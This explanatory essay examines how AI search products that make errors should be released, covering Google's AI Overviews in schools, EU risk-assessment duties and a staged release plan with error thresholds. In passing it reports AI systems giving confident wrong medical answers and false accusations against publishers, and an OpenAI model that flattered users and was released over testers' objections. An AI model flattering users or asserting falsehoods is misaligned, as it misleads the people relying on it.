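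The theory has two weaknesses. Google has refused to offer an off switch since 2024, so the ruling can explain at most why it still refuses. A switch for schools would also add little to the public evidence that search can be separated from AI answers, since Bing and DuckDuckGo offer one and Google ran a search engine without AI Overviews until 2024. American courts also tend to consider whether customers want two products separately, not whether engineers can separate them. The districts' requests for Search without AI answers are evidence of that demand whether or not Google grants them. Company lawyers could still advise against a switch because of even a small risk to a valuable ruling. The theory is plausible, but Google's commercial interest in getting people to use its AI explains its conduct just as well.

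### What a default takes away

Consent is the most obvious loss. Justin Reich, who studies educational technology at MIT, told Grabenstein that "nobody got to click a button" to decide whether it was time for AI Overviews in schools. Students, parents, teachers and administrators all had some claim to that decision, but none of them could make it until the districts found their filters. Under the November plan, administrators can make the decision but parents still cannot, which the Texas plaintiffs want to change.

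People who get AI search by default also don't expect faults the way volunteers do. A child searching on a school laptop has good reason to think the school chose whatever appears on the screen, so a wrong answer seems to have the school's approval. Common Sense Media considers the faults worst for the youngest users because they are the least able to tell fact from fiction or judge a source.

The third thing lost in a wide release is a comparison group. A company with a waitlist can admit half of the applicants at random and compare them with the half still waiting. Both halves are equally keen, so any difference in what they believe or how often they check is probably due to the product. When a feature is on for everyone, only the company can hold it back from a random group, so outside researchers have no comparison group.

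The school blocks have partly restored a basis for comparison. Los Angeles restricted chatbots in September but removed AI Overviews only in mid-November, so a change in students' search habits after that would be less likely to come from the chatbot ban. Researchers could compare it with the change over the same weeks in a district that still had AI Overviews, to account for holidays and exams. New York and Chicago acted at different times, which allows further comparisons. Students who see AI answers at home would make the results less clear, and researchers would have to work quickly because Google plans to make its own change to Search early in the new year.

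## Rival views and rules on releasing a system that errs

Schools in Los Angeles and New York blocked Google's AI answers only after Google had turned them on for everyone. People had long disagreed about what a company should do before releasing a product that widely. Much of the disagreement is about how much a company learns from a release and what people lose by waiting for it.

### Releasing early to learn

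A week into the Bing preview, Microsoft wrote that the only way to improve a product so unlike earlier ones was to have people use it, and that "this can't be done solely in the lab". After its AI search feature recommended eating rocks, Google wrote that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Under a similar policy, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases gradually stronger systems and corrects each one based on how the public uses it.

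The argument works well for questions that nobody would think to test, such as how many rocks to eat. Wide use also exposes rare faults sooner, as the detection formula predicts, and gives people the correct answers earlier.

The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* gives two views of the Bing launch. One is that Microsoft wanted a larger share of the search market and went against its own principles, which called for a well-prepared society and clear guidelines, neither of which existed yet. The other is that society may have to take part in developing a technology before it can work out rules for it, so the launch could have brought rules sooner. Any such effect was slow, since the EU first classed a chatbot as a search engine in August 2026, three and a half years after the launch.

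The argument is weakest on what a company learns from real use. The company finds out what people ask, but it could also learn this from a silent test on copied searches. It learns much less about whether its answers were right. It does need outside users to learn how people react to the answers, what they ask next and how they try to break the product, but it could learn much of this from a few thousand volunteers.

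Google's European launch is probably the best example of learning from an early release. According to Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments* (2025), some of the safeguards for AI Overviews in the EU were based on lessons from the earlier American launch, which made the product "safer for everybody, including new EU users". In effect, Americans tested the product for Europeans without being asked. The report gives no error rates from before and after the safeguards were added, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the product became. The safeguards did not prevent the false claims about the Munich publishers, which appeared about ten months after AI Overviews reached Germany.

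### Holding back until the product passes

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had written about the Bing complaints, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review before wide release, like the one for medicines. He argued that somebody should look closely at a product before a company introduces it to 100 million people. A drug company tests a medicine on small groups and then on larger ones, and can sell it only if a regulator decides the results are good enough.

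In The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС*, Jan Penfrat, an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, says he expects EU rules to make OpenAI better control the quality of ChatGPT's answers. He asks whether companies should sell chatbots as search engines at all if that is technically impossible. Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warns in the same report that badly chosen corrections could restrict users' freedom of expression and information.

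In a 2022 paper, Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington argued that a system that removes the steps of searching also removes people's chances to verify information, learn how to judge it and come across things they weren't looking for. A lower error rate would not fully answer this objection, and a test that counted only wrong answers would not measure these losses.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect. A drug is approved for particular conditions, but people can ask a search product anything, so a single pass mark would cover both questions about films and questions about chemotherapy. The product also changes after approval, whenever the model or the web changes. For instance, approval based on Gemini 2 would not have covered the rise in ungrounded answers that came with Gemini 3.

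Waiting also has a drawback, but a company can estimate roughly when it is worthwhile. Suppose its search engine would show 36 million AI answers a day, a right answer saves the reader two minutes, and a wrong one wastes 38 minutes on average. The company doesn't know whether its error rate is 4% or 9%.

| True error rate | Average effect per answer | Effect per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 minutes gained | 240,000 hours gained |
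| 9% | 1.6 minutes lost | 960,000 hours lost |

The bad product wastes four times as many hours a day as the good one saves, so immediate release does harm on average if the chance of having the bad product is above one in five. Testing can be worthwhile even if that chance is one in ten. A two-week test that would reveal the error rate gives up 240,000 hours a day if the product is good, or about 3 million hours on average over the two weeks. If the product is bad, the test saves 960,000 hours for each day it would have stayed up, or 96,000 on average. The test therefore saves more hours than it gives up if the bad product would otherwise have stayed up for more than about 32 days. Confident errors can easily go unnoticed for longer than that, so the case for a short test is strong. The case for waiting indefinitely is much weaker, because the hours given up increase every day while the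 company learns less and less.

Average time saved is a poor measure for medical questions. A patient who avoids fatty food on bad advice and becomes too weak for treatment does not benefit from the time that millions of other people save. The comparison with medicines fits such questions much better.

A release standard also needs someone to write it, and Common Sense Media's tests of Google's AI search show that an outside body can. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that the search features failed all five of Common Sense Media's "Red Lines" for severe harm and scored poorly on seven of its eight safety principles. Google had turned on AI Overviews for everyone in the United States two years earlier. If the same tests had been required before release, Google could have disputed the questions or fixed the faults before children saw the answers.

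### Releasing widely where errors are cheap

A compromise is to release the product to everyone, but only for questions where a wrong answer does little damage. This follows from the threshold formula for the trigger rule, and it avoids making people wait for help with crosswords because the same software might get a drug dose wrong.

The stakes depend on the person asking as well as on the question. Someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps may just be curious, or may be about to feed a relative with a weak immune system. A wrong answer about a company's reputation is trivial to most readers but could ruin the company.

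Software also has to sort the questions, and it makes mistakes. Suppose people ask 100 million questions a day and 5% of them are high-stakes. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would let through 250,000 high-stakes questions and withhold answers to 1.9 million harmless ones each day. If 9% of the answers to those high-stakes questions were wrong, readers would see 22,500 dangerous errors a day, which is still a large number but far fewer than the 450,000 they would see without the classifier.

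Google's European safeguards sort questions partly by the kind of content requested, rather than by the harm a wrong answer could do. Before an AI Overview appears, Google runs the query through classifiers that look for requests such as those for hate speech, sexually explicit or violent content, or content about people who are not public figures. A question about the normal range for a liver test involves none of these, so the classifiers can't replace a rule based on the harm an error could do. Google's separate limits on health questions were too loose to block the liver answers.

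### Comparing AI answers with the links they replace

Critics of the error counts point out that ordinary search misleads people too. An AI answer that is wrong 9% of the time could still leave people better informed if they would otherwise have read worse pages or given up. Suppose that nobody catches the AI's errors, and that people using links do as follows:

| Result for 1,000 questions | With AI answers | With links only |
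|---|---|---|
| Reader finds the right answer | 910 | 850 |
| Reader believes a wrong answer | 90 | 50 |
| Reader gives up | 0 | 100 |

AI search produces 60 more right answers than links do, but also 40 more wrong beliefs. Ignoring the time saved, it helps only if a wrong belief does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It can therefore be worse for medical questions, where giving up and asking a pharmacist may be a good outcome. The figures for links are invented, but any real comparison would need all three rows.

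The available evidence is thin. Google compared AI Overviews only with featured snippets, not with people reading several results. The experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues did include such people, and it found that those using the AI tool decided faster but not better.

Some people would otherwise ask a chatbot that doesn't search the web, and they may well be better off with an AI Overview. As more people get used to chatbots, comparing AI Overviews with links alone will be relevant to fewer users.

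Comparing averages for users leaves out the people the answers describe. In the Munich case, none of the linked pages contained the false claims, so ordinary search did the publishers almost no harm. Other people's faster searches did not compensate the publishers for those claims.

### The EU's duty to assess before launch

The main binding rule on launching AI search comes from the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess the systemic risks they create, at least once a year and before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These include effects on consumer protection, media freedom and the rights of children. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* also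 lists illegal content, elections, public security and people's physical and mental well-being. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

This duty requires companies to assess risks and take reasonable measures against them, but it sets no maximum error rate. A company could report that 9% of its answers were wrong, describe its safeguards and launch. Wrong museum dates hardly count as a systemic risk, while wrong medical advice or a false accusation against a business fits the categories better.

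Google wrote that it had developed its own method of assessing risk in the absence of guidance from regulators. Google lists 42 possible harms and considered 39 of them for Search. For each, it estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be without safeguards, then judges how well its own safeguards deal with the harm to arrive at the remaining risk.

Google carried out an assessment for AI Overviews before their EU launch, according to Ferrari (2025), in *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* explains that companies must send their assessments to regulators immediately but have until three months after receiving an independent audit to publish them. Google published its report in December 2025, earlier than the law required but about nine months after the launch. In the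 report, Google calls hallucinations in AI Overviews "very rare" but gives no rate. In Xu and colleagues' audit the following spring, 7% of claims did not appear in the source text the researchers could retrieve.

Regulators in two countries have asked the European Commission, which enforces these duties, to look more closely. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, did so in April 2026 after newspaper publishers complained. Its *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026) criticises Google for bundling AI Overviews with ordinary search, so that people use them without choosing to or accepting any terms, and notes that Germany's regulator had made a similar request. Google replied that AGCOM had no power to demand the information, and that AI Overviews and AI Mode are features of Search, not separate services. The publishers had complained about false information, but AGCOM was mainly concerned with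 lost visits to news sites and the variety of sources readers see.

ChatGPT's search came under the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act much later than Google's. The Commission classed it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with that status, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly search users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Because OpenAI had already opened the search feature to everyone in February 2025, the duty to assess risks before launch did not apply to that release, but it will apply to later changes.

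The harm formula supports the size threshold, since the same error rate does more damage with more users. But a start-up can release an unreliable search product without such an assessment, and a fast-growing one can pass the threshold long before anyone enforces the duties.

Some of ChatGPT may fall outside the rule. Its chat function often answers without searching, and the Commission calls ChatGPT as a whole a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. This matters for errors because answers that rely on training alone have no sources for readers to check. They also note that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to study whether AI Overviews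 take readers away from news sites.

### Whether anyone enforces it

The leading test of the pre-launch duty concerns sexual images, not wrong answers. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the social network X had assessed the risks of its chatbot, Grok, before adding it to the service. People had been using Grok to undress real people in photographs. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the duty to submit a risk assessment before deployment.

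None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She argues that X was required to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk", yet by one estimate Grok produced at least 23,000 such images. When her article appeared on 3 December, the Commission's investigation had run for more than ten months without a decision. If a case about plainly illegal images takes this long, a case about an AI search product's error rate would probably take longer.

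Audits provide less oversight than they should. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, because the auditors could not see the evidence. As a result, the areas under the most suspicion got the least independent checking. Several companies also changed how they score risks, which makes it harder to compare years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* had concluded that the first round of reports fell "far short" of what it could achieve.

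### Test exemptions and American law

Calling the public beta of an AI search product a test probably does not exempt it from the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and a product counts as being on the market even if it is free. The Act has a procedure for trials of certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These trials generally need participants' informed consent and may last six months, with one possible six-month extension. Ordinary AI search isn't on the high-risk list, so people who get it by default don't have this right to consent.

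The United States has no general duty like Article 34. The Federal Trade Commission, which received the congressional complaint about Google and schools, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, usually after release. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The lack of an off switch would help show that consumers can't reasonably avoid harm from default AI answers. To weigh that harm against the benefits, the Commission would need the comparison with ordinary search, which is mostly missing. Deception may be easier to prove if a company advertises an accuracy that its own tests contradict.

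### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and a companion profile on generative AI (2024) emphasise testing before release, monitoring and incident management, according to Eslamimehr (2026) in *SAGE*. The profile calls confident errors "confabulation" and treats them as one of the main risks of generative AI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies also promised not to release systems whose severe risks they could not sufficiently reduce. That promise concerns catastrophes, and Eslamimehr notes that publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company has carried it out.

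SAGE proposes a stricter arrangement for preventing catastrophic misuse, and parts of it suit AI search. Before release, the company signs a manifest that sets out the tests, unresolved findings, access limits, monitoring, rollback plan, approval and expiry date. If monitors detect a problem after release, they can restrict the service, switch off tools, fall back to a safer response or restore an earlier approved version. For AI search, the obvious safer response is the page of links. The company can't weaken a safety limit for convenience or revenue.

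### A release plan from start to finish

A hypothetical search engine with 20 million daily users wants to add AI answers. After the exclusions below, each user would see two of these answers a day. The plan combines elements of all the positions above, and each step has a drawback.

At launch the product shows only links for questions about medicines, symptoms, self-harm, legal deadlines, personal finance, elections and breaking news. It also does this for questions that link a named person or business to wrongdoing, and for questions on which it finds too few serious pages. These rules address the liver-test, Munich and rocks failures, but they also block many correct answers, and some risky questions will get past the classifier. AI answers stay off in school and children's accounts until an administrator or parent turns them on, so some families will have to wait for a useful tool.

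The company first tests the system on copied searches without showing users the results. It then admits volunteers, and later adds randomly chosen users, who see a notice and can turn the system off. Volunteers accept the risk, but the company also needs users who ask ordinary questions, which the enthusiasts in Bing's queue might not have done.

| Stage | People | Length | AI answers shown | Wrong answers at a 4% error rate |
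|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | 0 | 1 week | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteers | 20,000 | 4 weeks | 1.1 million | 45,000 |
| Random 1% | 200,000 | 2 weeks | 5.6 million | 224,000 |
| Random 10% | 2 million | 2 weeks | 56 million | 2.2 million |
| General release | 18 million | per day | 36 million | 1.4 million |

The test stages together produce fewer wrong answers than two days of general release, but they take nine weeks, during which a competitor may launch first and most users go without the product. After general release, one-tenth of users still see only links, so that the company can ask both groups questions with known answers and find out whether AI answers leave people better informed. Those users also miss whatever benefit the product brings.

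If readers report 1% of bad answers, a fault that occurs once in a million answers would bring fewer than one report on average, even after 56 million answers. Excluding subjects therefore has to protect people from the rare faults that would do the most damage.

To measure errors, two people independently check each of 2,750 randomly chosen answers at the end of each test stage, doing their own search before they open the linked pages. This catches errors that users don't notice and satisfaction ratings therefore miss. They also check 300 answers from each of ten subjects, because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate in one subject is high. If each check takes ten minutes and labor costs $40 an hour, the checking costs about $77,000 per stage.

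A second checker helps less if they tend to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. But if every checker misses the same 5% of errors, for instance because every page on the subject is out of date, and each independently misses 10% of the rest, Eslamimehr's formula gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. More checkers of the same kind could not bring this below 5%, so the company should hire some with specialist knowledge or other sources.

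**When to proceed.** If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, as in the example with minutes, the product helps only when its error rate is below 5%. The company therefore expands only if the checkers find 118 or fewer wrong answers among the 2,750. A product with a true error rate of 5% would pass this test about one time in twenty. A product with a 9% error rate, the figure from Oumi's test, would produce about 250 errors and almost certainly fail.

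Strict tests also stop good products. A product with a 4% error rate would pass each test about 80% of the time, but would have only about a 40% chance of passing all four at the first attempt. At 3% it would pass nearly every time, so the company has a good reason to improve the product before testing starts. The company also has to define a wrong answer in advance, or it will be strongly tempted to relabel errors as minor. If the product does much worse than average on a subject, the company adds that subject to the excluded list.

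Approval expires after six months or when the company changes the model, whichever comes first. This rule deals with faults like those in Claude Code, which later changes introduced, but it makes every upgrade slower and more expensive.

Any engineer on duty can pause the rollout. Only a safety lead who is outside the product team and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch can restart it. OpenAI overruled expert testers who felt its flattering model was off. Under this rule, their objection would have paused the release until somebody investigated. Some pauses will turn out to be false alarms. Automatic tests also halt the rollout if crashes or complaints rise too far above those of the control group.

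**How fast to withdraw.** The company aims to restore the page of links for everyone within 15 minutes, and to block a subject within an hour. A new fault that affected one answer in a thousand during the 10% stage would produce 4,000 bad answers in a day, about how long OpenAI's rollback took, and 167 in an hour. The company has to pay to keep the old results page working and to rehearse the switch, though it hopes never to need the old page. Withdrawal doesn't correct wrong answers that people have already read, so the company also notifies users who saw a serious error. To do this it must keep records of who saw what, which reduces their privacy.

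Anyone can complain about how an answer describes a person or business. The complaint form requires no account and accepts a screenshot, since the answer may have changed by the time a reviewer looks. During the review, searches for the name in the complaint show only links, without an AI answer. A similar overview still appeared eight days after the Munich publishers complained to Google. A fraudulent business could use the form to hide a true warning, but readers would still find the warning among the links. A reviewer replies within two working days and applies any correction to reworded searches too. The process requires staff for every language the product covers.

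Before each expansion, the company would publish the number of answers checked, the error rate for each subject, the excluded subjects and any withdrawals, including the results of tests it failed. It would keep the same measure from one release to the next, unlike the companies that changed their scoring under the EU's rules. Outsiders could then compare a figure such as one violation in 7 million queries with an ordinary error rate. Publishing these results would give competitors a number to quote in their advertisements and show spammers roughly which subjects still get AI answers. The company could keep the exact thresholds private to make the spammers' work harder.
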